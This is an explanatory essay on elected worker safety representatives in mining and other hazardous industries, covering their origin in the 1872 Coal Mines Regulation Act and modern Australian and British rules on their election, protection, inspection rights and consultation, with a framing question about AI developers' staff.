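# Elected safety representatives in hazardous industries, and whether AI developers could use them

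## What a safety representative is, and where the role began

A safety representative is a worker chosen by fellow workers or their union to act for them on health and safety, with legal rights to do so. These rights vary by country and industry, but they commonly include inspecting the workplace, seeing safety records and hearing about changes before managers make them. In some countries, representatives can also stop dangerous work. The role began in British coal mines in 1872 and spread to most kinds of work about a century later. It is especially important in mining, offshore oil and similar industries because they face major hazards, meaning dangers such as gas explosions that rarely happen but can kill many people at once.

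AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make decisions that may carry rare but grave dangers, and their technical staff are often closest to those dangers. Whether an arrangement designed for miners could help these staff when a company trains or releases a model depends on how it works in a mine and what it needs to work there.

### A representative at work

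The coal mines of New South Wales, Australia, have had miners' representatives since 1876. A site representative there is a miner who is elected by colleagues at the same mine and remains employed by it. The oldest part of the job is regular inspection. The representative goes through the mine, looking above all for the things that kill miners (bad air, coal dust, a weak roof, a faulty electrical fitting), and writes a report.

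The representative may also take part when managers assess the risk of a task, and may help investigate when something goes wrong. Some colleagues represent a single work group, and they can take problems they cannot settle to the site representative. The site representative has the backing of an industry representative, who works full-time for the union, has powers at many mines and is not paid by any of them.

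This account comes from *Guardians of Mine Safety* (Quinlan, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Mining and Energy Union funded. That union and another found the 48 interviewees, most of them union members, so the account relies on people with reason to favour the role. The researchers, two of whom had worked for government safety regulators, state that they prepared the report independently.

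Several other people at a mine deal with safety and are easily confused with the representative. A company safety officer may check the same machinery and worry about the same hazards, but managers appoint the officer, who answers to them. The two can still agree. Quinlan and colleagues recount that before a fatal accident at a mine in Ballarat in 2024, both the workers and the company's own safety manager had expressed concern about the mining method involved.

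A government inspector works for the inspectorate, the state body that inspects workplaces and enforces safety law. Inspectors have the authority of the state, but they visit and then leave. A union negotiator practises collective bargaining, which means settling terms such as pay and hours with the employer. A safety representative does not negotiate these terms, but the role is not always fully separate from the union. In New South Wales coal mining, the union runs the representatives' elections and pays the industry representatives' salaries.

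A joint safety committee is a standing body of managers and worker representatives that discusses safety and can usually only make recommendations. A safety representative may sit on one but can inspect without its agreement, which matters when the committee stalls. Metal miners told Quinlan and colleagues, in the same union-funded interviews, that serious problems could go unresolved for years despite the committees at their mines.

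### Degrees of influence

Researchers often rank these arrangements by how much say they give workers. In a review of the research, WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, describes one scale that runs from no involvement, through information and consultation, to negotiation. For safety representatives, it helps to distinguish four degrees of say.

- Being told: the employer informs workers of a hazard or of a decision.
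- Being consulted: the employer must inform workers and hear their views before deciding, and then decides alone.
- Holding a veto or a stop-work power: a representative can legally halt work for others. (One worker's right to refuse a dangerous task is a separate and narrower thing.)
- Deciding jointly: neither side can go ahead without the other.

A representative in an Australian coal mine is mostly at the second degree and, when there is serious danger, at the third. The representative can then halt a job but cannot choose what the mine does instead. Joint decisions are confined to small matters. In New South Wales, for example, the mine operator, the unions and a majority of the workers have to agree on the procedure for electing site representatives, and the state's chief inspector settles it if they cannot.

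The line between the first two degrees blurs easily. In the metal mines that Quinlan and colleagues studied, managers treated consultation as explaining changes they were going to make anyway. WorkSafe's review calls this sort of involvement "shallow" and finds it far more common than involvement that changes decisions.

The right to inspect falls outside the scale because it gives representatives no say over any decision. But it frees them from relying on what managers choose to disclose, and the rights higher on the scale are less useful without it. For some decades, it was nearly the only right that miners' representatives had.

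### Why miners wanted inspectors of their own

Accidents in British collieries killed 1,484 people in 1866 and 1,190 in 1867, according to the government inspectors' returns that Boyd published in *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879). The state had inspected coal mines since 1850, but thinly, and throughout the 1860s miners' meetings petitioned for more inspectors and more frequent visits. They argued that many colliery managers were incompetent. The owners opposed any interference in the running of their mines and particularly disliked the idea of junior inspectors looking around underground. Some inspectors did not side with the miners either. One, Higson, wrote that he often found men working in great danger for lack of roof props while props lay unused a few yards away.

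The government's bill of February 1872 contained a clause that let miners inspect the mine themselves. According to Boyd, the miners approved of the bill but objected to this one clause, because men who gave a mine a bad report would risk their jobs there. Boyd was not a partisan of the miners and had no obvious reason to invent the complaint. He dedicated his book to George Elliot, who ran collieries and spoke for the owners' interests in Parliament.

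The clause became law all the same, as general rule 30 in section 51 of the Coal Mines Regulation Act 1872. *The Law of Collieries*, an 1884 handbook by Fowler and Lewis, prints it in full. People employed in a mine could appoint two of their number to inspect it, paid for by the miners themselves. At least once a month, the two men could go to every part of the mine, including the airways, the old workings and the machinery, and the mine had to give them every assistance. The manager could go with them. They had to write and sign a true report in a book kept at the mine, and under the next rule any government inspector or employee could read the book and copy from it.

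An owner or manager who broke the rule faced a fine of up to £20. But the clause itself did not give the two men power to stop work, require the manager to act on their report or protect them from dismissal. *Representing workers on occupational safety and health* (Walters and Quinlan, 2019) identifies the statute as the first anywhere to entitle workers to representation on health and safety.

Miners made little use of it at first, and Boyd notes that few such inspections took place in the Act's first year. When Parliament discussed the matter in 1878, Thomas Burt, a miners' leader who had become an MP, gave a more mundane explanation than fear, which was that going round a large colliery took a long time and the men were paying for it.

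Miners in New South Wales asked for something very similar before the British bill appeared. In December 1871, colliery delegates in the Hunter Valley demanded the right to appoint a "check inspector" and, if necessary, to pay him. (Miners in both places also wanted check-weighmen, whom they paid to verify the weight of coal that determined their wages.) A petition from 850 miners followed in June 1872. They complained that the existing law had no rules for known hazards and that government inspectors could not stop work in a dangerous place. They argued that a check inspector could speak openly to the government inspector and give evidence "without any fear of losing his employment".

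One group of miners asked for their own inspectors as a protection against dismissal, while another distrusted the same idea because it would invite dismissal. The two groups probably had different people in mind. The New South Wales petition asked for the right to appoint "a person" at the miners' expense, who did not have to be employed at the colliery. The British clause required two of the mine's own employees, who could lose their jobs.

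The New South Wales Parliament's *An Act to make better provision for the Regulation of Coal Mines* became law on 11 May 1876, after opposition from coal owners and a failed bill. The Act followed the British wording. It gave the miners monthly inspections, while government inspectors visited once every eight weeks, but only two men who worked at the mine could carry out the miners' inspections.

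The British miners' fear proved justified. In 1886 the New South Wales union took the matter to parliament after the Greta colliery suspended its check inspectors. After an explosion at Mount Kembla killed 96 men and boys in 1902, a commissioner asked the miner James Silcock whether he could have raised matters with the check inspectors. "You can do a lot of things if you want to get the sack", he replied. Quinlan and colleagues, who collected these cases for their union-funded history, say they led to pressure for a second kind of inspector, independent of any one mine. Today's industry representatives descend from these inspectors.

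The same history shows that a report alone could do little. A check inspector, whose job was to find and record hazards, had reported dangerous levels of coal dust at the Bellbird colliery before an explosion there killed 21 miners in 1923. Neither his report nor the other warning signs led anyone to prevent it. Three years later, the state gave check inspectors the right to investigate serious incidents and to see the government inspectors' reports.

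### From coal to every workplace

New Zealand, the other Australian colonies and some Canadian provinces copied the arrangement from the 1880s onwards. France and Belgium introduced similar miners' inspectors in the 1890s. For most of a century, the idea stayed largely within mining.

The change came with a British committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972 on how to replace a patchwork of safety laws with a single general one. The committee counted more than 5,500 inspections of coal mines by workmen's representatives in 1970 and reported very close cooperation between the representatives, the managers and the inspectorate. Robens was in part describing an industry he had run himself, as he had chaired the National Coal Board, which operated the country's state-owned mines, until 1971. The committee also pointed to Sweden, whose law already provided for safety representatives and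 joint committees.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. It made it possible for recognised unions, meaning those an employer had agreed to bargain with, to appoint safety representatives in any industry. Norway and Sweden both passed broad work environment laws in 1977 that gave representatives stronger powers, including the power to halt dangerous work. In 1989 the European Community's framework directive required employers in every member state to consult workers or their representatives on safety. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted a general convention on occupational safety in 1981 and Convention No. 176, on mines, in 1995. The latter includes the right of miners to choose their own safety representatives.

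Walters and Quinlan argue that the reforms of the 1970s rested on an assumption that no longer holds. Lawmakers expected trust and a shared interest in safety, and strong unions made it reasonable to expect managers to cooperate, but unions have since weakened. The miners of the 1870s, who built their arrangement during open conflict with the owners, may therefore be a better guide to the present than the Robens committee. Both men also worked on the union-funded study of New South Wales, so the two works do not independently support each other. Still, the claim about assumptions is easy to check against the laws themselves, since a duty to consult does little where nobody can insist on it.

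The general model also replaced the older one in some mines. In 2013 New South Wales replaced the site representatives in its metal mines with the ordinary kind, who act for one work group instead of the whole site, while its coal mines kept their own representatives. New Zealand had dropped its mine-specific law altogether, but it restored separate rules for mining, with stronger representatives modelled on Australia's, after an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010.

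### Two reasons for the role, and an objection

People defend safety representatives on two main grounds. The first is that workers know things that managers do not. In 1872 this argument partly reflected some managers' lack of education. When the new Act required managers to hold certificates, some owners put forward men who could not read or write. Managers have qualifications now, and the argument is based instead on the detailed knowledge that workers gain from doing a job every day. New South Wales law provides for a separate electrical representative in coal mines, and more mines have begun to appoint a mechanical one because the machinery has become more complex.

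The second ground is that workers bear risks that managers may discount. This was clear in the arguments before the 1872 Act, when the owners wanted safety rules that would not interfere with the economical working of collieries and the men wanted rules that bound the owners whatever the cost. Each side knew what the other wanted. WorkSafe's review adds an ethical argument that people exposed to a hazard ought to have a say in it even if their say prevents no injuries.

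These grounds lead to different designs. If missing knowledge were the only problem, a manager who asked good questions and listened would solve it, and nobody would need an election or a statute. If managers sometimes know of a risk and accept it on other people's behalf, workers need someone whom managers cannot silence. WorkSafe favours the second view, and its best evidence concerns schemes in which workers help to redesign their own tasks. Evaluations repeatedly found that the success of these schemes depended on how open managers were to them. Their openness should hardly matter if managers and workers always wanted the same thing.

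The standing objection to safety representatives is that safety is the employer's responsibility, and a second line of authority blurs it. If a roof falls after a representative has inspected it, for example, it may be unclear who is at fault. The 1872 Act required every mine but the smallest to have one certificated manager in charge of daily supervision, and Boyd records that the government refused to create a second grade of certificate because responsibility had to rest on a single person. Miners also had reason to want responsibility kept clear. When collieries drew up their local rules in 1873, some owners tried to shift responsibility for propping the roof onto the men, and in Scotland the dispute nearly led to a strike. The Home Secretary answered that the men could go on setting the props, under the manager's supervision and responsibility.

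His answer works for inspection too. A representative who looks and reports takes no decision away from anyone, and a manager who ignores the report is, if anything, more clearly to blame. The Robens committee took a similar line when it called safety "first and foremost a matter of efficient management" but "not a management prerogative". Stopping work is harder to reconcile with the objection, because a representative who halts a coal face has made a decision about production, and the company bears the cost if there was no danger. Coal employers in New South Wales have tolerated this. In 2013 the minister responsible told parliament that the state's Minerals Council, which represents mining companies, agreed with the union about the coal representatives, although it is easier to agree to keep a scheme that has run for over a century than to start one.

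## How representatives are chosen, trained and protected

Managers should not be able to choose the safety representative who can stop work at their coal face, or remove that representative for doing so. Coal-mining law in Queensland and New South Wales covers this in detail, including who pays for the ballot to elect representatives.

### Elections at the mine

Under the version of Queensland's *Coal Mining Safety and Health Act 1999* in force since 1 July 2026, workers at a coal mine may elect one or two of their colleagues as site representatives. An election takes place only when a post falls vacant and a worker requests an election in writing. The mine's senior manager and any union with members there then have seven days to agree whether the union, the manager or a qualified outsider will run it. If they cannot agree, the state's chief inspector of coal mines appoints someone. The ballot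 is always secret, a trained returning officer supervises it, and the mine operator pays the reasonable costs. Workers do not have to belong to a union to vote or stand.

The workers decide how long a representative serves, and the term is three years if they do not set one. A majority of them can vote the representative out. The state's minister can also remove a representative whose performance is unsatisfactory, but must give reasons and may have to defend the decision in court. The mine's managers cannot remove a representative directly, but a representative who stops working at the mine loses the post, so the company can end the role by dismissing the person, even if the workers object. The rules against reprisal therefore matter at least as much as the voting rules.

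New South Wales has similar rules. Under the state's *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Act 2013*, as it stood in November 2024, site representatives serve for three years and a majority of the workers can remove them. A mine can have more than one only if the operator agrees or the regulator directs it. The main difference is that misconduct cases go to the Industrial Relations Commission, a state tribunal, rather than to a minister. The tribunal can disqualify a representative who has used the role for an improper purpose or used information gained in it for anything outside the role. Anyone harmed by the misuse, including a mining company, can apply for the disqualification, but the company cannot impose it.

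Other countries have different rules on who chooses representatives. In Britain, under the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977, a recognised union appoints representatives from among the employees and does not have to hold a ballot. In American mines, under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act 1977 and its regulations, two or more miners can designate a representative, who does not have to work at the mine. In Sweden, unions appoint regional representatives, who visit small firms that have at least one union member but no joint safety committee.

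The American threshold is the easiest to meet and suits miners who trust nobody at their own mine, but the representative may speak for only two people out of several hundred. British representatives have a union's backing from the start, but the 1977 regulations don't cover workers whose employer recognises no union. An election by everyone at the mine avoids both problems if somebody is willing to stand.

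### Training and paid time

A worker elected as a site safety representative in a Queensland coal mine can take office only with qualifications that the industry's safety advisory committee recognises. *Safeguarding Workers* (Walters, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016), a study of the state's coal mines funded by the miners' union, lists these as risk management, safety investigation and communication. Acting as a site representative without them is an offence. The one exception is that if workers think an operation is unsafe and no representative is available, those affected can elect any two of their number on the spot to inspect it, qualified or not.

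Site representatives need training because they have to judge whether the mine's written procedures really control a risk, and because a manager can easily dismiss someone who doesn't understand those procedures. But a required qualification can also keep people out, so it matters who sets it. Queensland's committee has members from the mine operators, the workers and the inspectorate. A statutory commissioner used to chair it, but the *Resources Safety and Health Queensland and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2026* lets the minister choose the chair.

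In New South Wales, a mine operator must ensure that a newly elected representative takes an accredited course as soon as reasonably practicable, and must give time off for it without loss of pay. A company that breaches either duty faces a fine of up to 500 penalty units, the fixed sums Australian statutes use to set fines. Without such a rule, the operator would have good reason to delay, because an untrained representative cannot issue a provisional improvement notice, a written demand that the mine remedy a breach of safety law.

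Miners paid for their own inspections in the 1870s, but modern law has moved much of the cost to the mine. In Queensland, the time a representative spends on the role counts as part of their ordinary duties as a mine worker.

The union provides much of the support beyond the basic qualifications. In June 2026 the Mining and Energy Union's *Safety champions gather to resist gutting of mine WHS laws* (2026) announced a week-long conference for Queensland's site representatives, with sessions on mine inspections, serious incidents, fatigue and health monitoring. Inspectors and safety professionals were also to attend. Judging by the title, the conference was also meant to oppose what the union calls the gutting of mine work health and safety laws.

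### Why there is a second tier

Industry representatives exist because site representatives have to keep working for the managers they challenge. In Queensland, the union may appoint up to three industry representatives after a ballot of its members. They serve for up to four years and, as in New South Wales, the union pays them. Each must hold one of the statutory certificates of competency that mine managers and other mining officials hold, so that they can argue with a manager about technical matters.

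New South Wales gives the government more say. The Mining and Energy Union nominates candidates, and the minister appoints them after any checks on their criminal record and past employment that the minister considers appropriate. But the minister must appoint a suitable nominee whenever fewer than four people hold the position.

Industry representatives have some legal powers that site representatives lack. In Queensland, an industry representative can enter any part of any coal mine at any time, while a site representative must give reasonable notice even at the mine where they work. Industry representatives also take part in investigations of serious accidents. In New South Wales, they represent all workers at the state's coal mines, as if these workers formed a single work group. They can therefore see when a failure at one mine is about to happen again at another.

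Still, the two kinds of representative differ mainly in their employment rather than their powers. Both can inspect a mine, examine its safety documents and tell an inspector that its safety system is inadequate. But a site representative can raise a concern and then pass it to an industry representative, who can pursue it for months without worrying about next year's roster.

In New South Wales, the Act gives the power to suspend mining operations to the industry representative, who can delegate it in writing to a trained site representative. The site representative may use it only if the industry representative is unavailable or cannot reach the mine at short notice. Whether or not legislators intended this, someone from outside the mine therefore normally makes the decision most likely to anger the mine's management.

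Day to day, the site representative inspects the mine, takes complaints and knows the people and the equipment. The industry representative visits, advises and steps in when a problem is serious or remains unresolved. In union-funded interviews by Quinlan and colleagues, coal miners described the industry representatives as valued mentors who did not interfere with the site representatives' work. Some said that being able to call on one was enough to settle a problem.

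It is harder to tell how much this depends on a strong union. Walters, Johnstone and colleagues compared inspection records from 19 Queensland mines and interviewed 14 site representatives from 13 of them, along with four from elsewhere. The union estimated that about 3% of workers were members at three of the 19 mines, and none of the 14 site representatives came from those three. At a mine like that, the industry representative may be the only support a site representative has, but it may also be that nobody there would think of calling one.

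### What metal miners lost

Metal miners in New South Wales also once had both site and industry representatives. They campaigned for their own inspectors from the 1880s and gradually won them after 1900. The state removed the industry representatives from metal mines in 2004 and replaced the site representatives with work-group representatives in 2013.

Quinlan and colleagues found no sign that anyone had judged the old arrangement ineffective. They attribute its removal to a drive to bring mining law into line with general safety law, starting with regulations in 2000 that diluted the metal miners' provisions. Their evidence on what followed is specific but less secure, because the unions found the interviewees. Some of the new representatives had taken up the role informally and without training, and some work groups had no representative. No elected person spoke for the whole site, and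 no outsider could be called in.

In coal mines, the 2013 law added the work-group representatives to the two existing tiers. The mining companies' association, the NSW Minerals Council, called the process of consulting workers complex and inefficient in its submission to a review of the law, *Statutory Review of the Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites)* (2020). It asked for coal mines to be free to drop the work-group representatives and keep the older mining ones, the opposite of what metal mines had done. But the coal miners interviewed by Quinlan and colleagues described carefully negotiated protocols that kept the three kinds of representative from interfering with each other. Neither side offered measurements to support its account.

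Kym Bills, a specialist in transport and petroleum safety, led that review. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) laws proposed amendments*, his report reached parliament in November 2020 with 40 recommendations. The regulator promised to start on 25 of them and consulted on the 15 more complex ones in April and May 2021. Bills and an inquiry by the upper house of the state parliament both suggested that the government consider bringing industry representatives back to metal mines.

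In March 2026 the law was again under review and the question was still open. Quinlan and colleagues recommended restoring both tiers, with at least two industry representatives for metal mines. The NSW Mine Workers Alliance (2026), the union body they wrote the study for, argued that local representatives often lack the time, resources or authority to deal with entrenched problems.

### Reprisal and the difficulty of proving it

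In 1886 the Greta colliery openly suspended its check inspectors. Modern retaliation tends to be less open. Digging Deeper, an earlier inquiry into mine safety in New South Wales, found that employers reassigned workers who had stopped a job for safety reasons. Metal miners still reported this to Quinlan and colleagues in 2025 and 2026, in interviews where fear of retribution was a constant theme. The researchers also identified several cases in which employers had apparently punished representatives. A company can retaliate even less visibly by letting a contract lapse or promoting somebody else.

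Queensland law gives mine safety representatives considerable protection on paper. A mine operator, contractor or supervisor who penalises a site representative for doing the job faces a fine of up to 200 penalty units. A representative who unnecessarily impedes production faces the same maximum. Disadvantaging any representative for using a legal power carries a fine of up to 500 units. Harming anyone for raising a safety issue at a coal mine carries a fine of up to 1,000 units, and the victim can sue for damages. Harm here includes intimidation, financial loss and damage to a career or reputation.

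In New South Wales, threatening or intimidating an industry representative can lead to two years in prison. The offence also covers threats against people who are assisting an industry representative, but it does not otherwise cover site representatives, who are the ones who could lose their jobs at the mine. For most purposes, site representatives have to rely on the general Work Health and Safety Act 2011 for protection.

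These offences all depend on why a manager acted, which is hard to prove. A miner who is moved to a worse job after filing a critical report can prove that both events happened, but not easily that one caused the other. The manager may have left no record of the reason, except perhaps in company emails, and the company can nearly always offer another explanation, such as a gap in a different crew. If the move comes six months after the report, the timing doesn't help to show a link either.

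Lawmakers have tried to ease this in several ways. Under the Queensland Act, the safety complaint need only have been a substantial reason for the harm, not the sole reason. Under the general Act in New South Wales, once there is evidence of a forbidden reason, the employer has to prove that it was not the main one. American mining law addresses the delay by allowing a dismissed miner to be reinstated while the case goes on, as long as the complaint is not frivolous. This would be especially useful for a Queensland site representative, whose office ends with the job. By the time damages are paid, the workers may have elected somebody else, or the dismissal may have deterred them from electing anyone.

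None of these rules does much to help someone who is passed over for promotion. An ordinary worker can complain to a Queensland inspector, and officials must normally keep the worker's name confidential. But secrecy cannot help a site representative, because the mine must post a notice with the representative's photograph and contact details where workers will see it.

### Contractors and labour-hire workers

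Much of mining no longer has a workforce of permanent employees, in which everyone with an interest in the mine's safety can vote for the representative. Walters, Johnstone and colleagues describe how Queensland's coal companies used more contractors and non-union contract labour during the 1990s. The companies also flew in workers from elsewhere, which loosened the ties between the miners, the mining towns and the union.

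Rules built around employment leave out contractors' staff and agency workers. In Britain, a representative under the 1977 regulations is chosen from one employer's employees and represents them, so a contractor's staff can have one only if their own employer recognises a union. Queensland's coal law includes them by defining a "coal mine worker" as anyone who carries out work at a coal mine, including contractors and their employees. Labour-hire agencies count as contractors, so agency workers can vote and stand in elections for site representatives. The law bans both contractors and the mine operator from penalising those representatives.

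The right to stand is less useful to agency workers, who can lose their work at a mine without being dismissed. If a mine asks an agency to send a different person next month, the agency may keep the worker on its books, and each company can say that it has not sacked anyone. But the worker no longer works at the mine, so they cannot be its representative. It would not be surprising if few agency workers stood. Quinlan and colleagues report that fear of speaking up was worst among contractors and labour-hire workers, and in mines where the union was weak. An industry representative is probably most useful to these workers, because neither the mine nor the agency employs the representative.

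### The employers' case against union nomination

Mining companies have objected to industry representatives more than to elected ones. Industry spokespeople in Queensland have argued that representatives' powers are excessive and could threaten productivity if union representatives used them too zealously, according to *A study of the role of workers' representatives in health and safety* (Walters, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2014), the full report of the union-funded Queensland research. Relations between the companies and the union are hostile, and a union in a pay dispute might be tempted to find a safety problem.

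Safety work and union campaigning can overlap. The union's conference in June 2026 trained site representatives and also discussed how to resist the state government's changes to safety law. The industry representatives' mandate is also open to question, because they act for every coal miner in Queensland but only union members can vote for them. At some mines, only about 3% of workers belonged to the union.

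Legal limits on the role address part of the objection. An industry representative commits an offence by using a power for any purpose other than safety or by unnecessarily impeding production, and the minister can end the appointment. In New South Wales, appointees must hold a workplace entry permit under general safety law, and they lose the post if they lose the permit. A company that suspects abuse can therefore take its evidence to the authorities. Walters, Johnstone and colleagues concluded that representatives took care to stay within these limits, partly because they expected to be accused of exceeding them. The union funded that research, but a New Zealand royal commission with no such tie recommended similar arrangements after the Pike River explosion.

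The harder question is who should pay a representative from outside the mine. If the mines did so directly, the representative would depend on them again. Most of the people Quinlan and colleagues interviewed wanted the unions to pay for any new industry representatives in metal mines, so that workers would see them as independent. Queensland's metal mines use a different arrangement, however, as did those in New South Wales before 2004. The companies may not want to take their objections very far. International Coal News reported that the Queensland Resources Council, which speaks for them, wanted to narrow the industry representatives' power to suspend operations but denied trying to abolish the role.

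## Rights to inspect, to be informed and to be consulted

Most of a representative's work is finding problems, reporting them and trying to get managers to deal with them, well before anyone considers suspending operations. General safety law in Australia and Britain sets out how this should happen.

The Australian rules are in Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), a model Act that most states and territories have adopted with local changes. In Britain, the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* apply where an employer recognises a union, and separate 1996 regulations cover employees without union-appointed representatives. The workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), prints both sets in *Consulting workers on health and safety* (2014), with an official code and its own guidance. Employers must obey the regulations. If they are prosecuted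 and have not followed the code, they must show that they complied with the law in some other way. The guidance is optional, but some of the most useful rules appear only there.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose workers at a smelter tell their representative that the extraction fan above a furnace keeps cutting out.

In Australia, an elected safety representative can inspect any area where a member of their work group works, after giving reasonable notice. They need no notice after an incident or when someone faces a serious and imminent risk. A British representative must give written notice and can formally inspect the same area only once every three months, unless the employer agrees to more or there has been a substantial change in working conditions, certain accidents or new information about a hazard from the Health and Safety Executive. The three-month limit doesn't apply to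 investigating a worker's safety complaint. British employers must also let the representative talk to workers in private. If a manager refuses access, representatives in both countries can ask the inspectorate to enforce their rights.

Modern rules on written records are looser than those of the 1872 Act, which required a signed report book. The British code tells representatives to report unsafe conditions to the employer, normally in writing, and HSE supplies a form for this. The Australian Act prescribes no form for an ordinary report. A written report establishes a date by which managers knew about a hazard, though it doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

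The manager then has to respond. HSE's guidance says that managers who decide against a repair, or can't make it within a reasonable time, should give their reasons in writing. But the regulations don't require this and set no deadline. In Australia, employers must meet a representative who reasonably asks for a discussion, and whoever speaks for the employer must be senior and competent enough to do so. Both sides must make reasonable efforts to settle the matter.

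If the manager still does nothing, a trained Australian representative can issue a provisional improvement notice. The representative must first consult the employer and must reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the Act. The notice must allow at least eight days to remedy the breach. It can recommend a particular repair, but the employer may fix the problem in another way.

The employer has seven days to ask an inspector to review the notice, and the request suspends it until the inspector confirms, changes or cancels it. An employer who neither complies in time nor asks for a review commits an offence. However, the notice has to identify a breach of the law, so it is better suited to a fault such as a broken fan than to doubts about whether a new furnace is a good idea.

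British representatives have no equivalent, but they can take the problem to a joint safety committee or an inspector. If the employer repairs the fan, HSE's guidance says the representative should have a chance to inspect it again and record whether the repair is satisfactory.

In Australia, either side can also ask for an inspector once reasonable efforts to settle the matter have failed. The inspector can order improvements or prohibit an activity. But once an inspector has issued a notice on a matter, or decided not to, the representative can no longer issue a provisional notice on it.

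### What a representative may see

An Australian employer must give representatives access to the information it has about hazards affecting their work group and about those workers' health and safety. The sections of Safe Work Australia's model Act that create this duty make an exception only for personal and medical information, which the employer must withhold unless the worker consents or nobody could identify the worker from it. They make no exception for trade secrets. The Act relies instead on the threat of disqualifying representatives who misuse information, as New South Wales mining law does.

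British representatives can inspect and copy workplace documents that safety law requires the employer to keep, except for the health records of identifiable people. The employer must also provide any other information it has that they need for their work. According to the code, this includes proposed changes that affect safety, technical information from manufacturers and consultants, accident records and the results of safety measurements. But the employer can withhold information from this second category if:

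- disclosing it would be against the interests of national security;
- another law forbids its disclosure;
- it concerns a particular person who has not consented;
- disclosing it would cause "substantial injury" to the business, or to whoever supplied the information, for reasons other than its effect on health, safety or welfare;
- the employer obtained it for use in legal proceedings.

The exception for substantial injury can protect trade secrets. A smelter could probably withhold an alloy recipe that a competitor wanted, but the wording doesn't seem to protect a report merely because it would force the company to buy a new fan. The exception for legal proceedings matters most after an accident. If the company commissioned an investigation for its defence in court, the representatives may be unable to see the fullest account of what went wrong.

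In both countries, the right covers only information that the employer already has. HSE tells employers they don't need to obtain extra information for representatives. If a company has never measured the fumes in the furnace bay, and no other rule requires it to, representatives can't use this right to get measurements.

Disputes about access are awkward because the employer first judges whether an exception applies, and the representative can't check that judgement without seeing the document. HSE says the two sides should normally use their ordinary procedures for employment disputes, with help from Acas, the public conciliation service, if necessary. Inspectors can enforce some procedural duties. Under the 1977 regulations, a representative can complain to an employment tribunal if refused time off or pay, but not if refused a document.

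In Australia, refusing a safety representative access to the information is an offence, and the representative can ask for an inspector. Queensland also lets either side take the dispute to its Industrial Relations Commission, as Safe Work Australia explains in *Improving dispute resolution under the model work health and safety laws* (2026).

### What counts as consultation

Under the Australian Act, an employer consulting workers must share the relevant information, give them a reasonable opportunity to express their views and contribute to the decision, take those views into account, and tell them the outcome in a timely manner. If the workers have a representative, the employer must include that person. The duty applies when the employer assesses risks, decides how to reduce them or proposes changes that may affect safety. An employer planning to buy a new furnace, for example, must consult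 workers about its safety before ordering it.

British employers must consult representatives "in good time" about any measure that may substantially affect safety. They must also consult on safety training and on the safety consequences of new technology, including while they are planning it. The regulations don't define "in good time", but HSE interprets it as leaving enough time before a decision to inform the representatives, hear their views and take account of them. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005) give the term a similar meaning in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, a study funded by HSE, and add that consultation implies that some action will follow.

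Neither country sets a minimum number of days for workers to respond, and neither generally requires employers to give reasons for rejecting workers' views, though Australian employers do have to report the outcome. A manager who writes "we considered your views and are going ahead" may well have met the requirement if the views really were considered, which is hard to check afterwards. HSE's guidance on the 1996 regulations says that employers don't have to keep written records of consultation, although they may have to convince an inspector that it took place.

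### Workplaces without a recognised union

The Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996 apply to employees in Britain who have no union-appointed safety representative. For example, their employer might not recognise a union, or the union might represent only its own members. A company may therefore have to follow the 1977 regulations for some staff and the 1996 regulations for the rest.

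The 1996 regulations require consultation on the same subjects, also in good time, but let the employer choose whether to consult staff directly, through representatives they elect, or both. In a small firm, regular conversations may be enough. HSE suggests meetings, staff councils, email or surveys for larger ones. An employer who has been consulting elected representatives can switch to direct consultation by telling the representatives and the staff. Employees therefore have a right to be consulted, but they cannot insist on having a representative.

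Elected representatives have weaker powers than union-appointed ones. They can raise hazards and other safety concerns with the employer and speak for their colleagues when an inspector visits. They are entitled to the information they need for consultation, to certain accident records, and to paid time off and training at the employer's expense. But the 1996 regulations give them no right to carry out inspections, investigate accidents or require the employer to set up a safety committee.

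HSE says employers must give long-term agency staff the information they need to work safely but can choose whether to include them in consultation.

These differences affect many people. Walters, Nichols and colleagues noted in 2005 that only about seven million of Britain's 21 million workers belonged to a union. After reviewing earlier research, they concluded that the newer rules were an inadequate substitute for union representation.

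### Joint safety committees

In British Columbia, Canada, any workplace with at least 20 workers must have a joint safety committee. A workplace with 10 to 19 workers needs a single worker representative with the same duties as far as practicable, according to *Joint health & safety committees and worker health & safety representatives*, a guide from the province's safety regulator, WorkSafeBC. Australian and British employers usually have to set up a committee only when asked. A representative or any five workers can request one in Australia, while in Britain at least two union-appointed representatives must request it in writing.

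Committees in British Columbia deal with complaints, advise on proposed changes to equipment and work processes, and make sure inspections and accident investigations take place. New members receive eight hours of training, and each committee must have a written assessment of its effectiveness every year. In Ontario, committees must meet at least every three months and inspect the workplace monthly, according to *Know the role of health and safety representatives and committees*, from the legal information site Steps to Justice.

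Employers don't usually have a majority on safety committees. In Australia, at least half the members must be workers whom the employer did not nominate, and HSE advises that managers should not outnumber employee representatives. But the committees can only make recommendations, which limits the value of equal numbers. An employer can refuse to pay for a new fan even if every member agrees that the old one needs replacing.

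Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act makes it a little harder for employers to reject a safety committee's recommendations. An employer must respond to written recommendations within 21 days, giving a timetable for those it accepts and written reasons for those it rejects. The employer still decides, but workers can show the reasons to an inspector.

### Common failures and attempted remedies

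The metal miners of New South Wales had a legal right to be consulted, but their managers used consultation to explain changes they were going to make anyway. An inspector who arrives after the new equipment is running can prosecute, but can't easily restore the choice the workers should have had. Good law may also not be enough. Walters, Nichols and colleagues listed several other conditions for effective consultation, including committed senior managers, competent risk assessment, outside inspection and union support, and found them missing in most of their ten case studies. Practice varied widely even in the chemical industry, which they had chosen because they expected high standards there.

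Committees also commonly fail by spending their time on small repairs. *Making Participation Work in the New Economy* (Hall, King and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 888 worker representatives in Ontario about changes they had attempted over the previous couple of years. About 80% had tried to improve housekeeping and 71% had sought new or better protective equipment, but only about half had tried to improve ventilation and 44% to change workloads. This fits the worry that representatives ask for what managers will readily grant, though it doesn't prove that they neglected serious problems, since not every workplace has bad ventilation.

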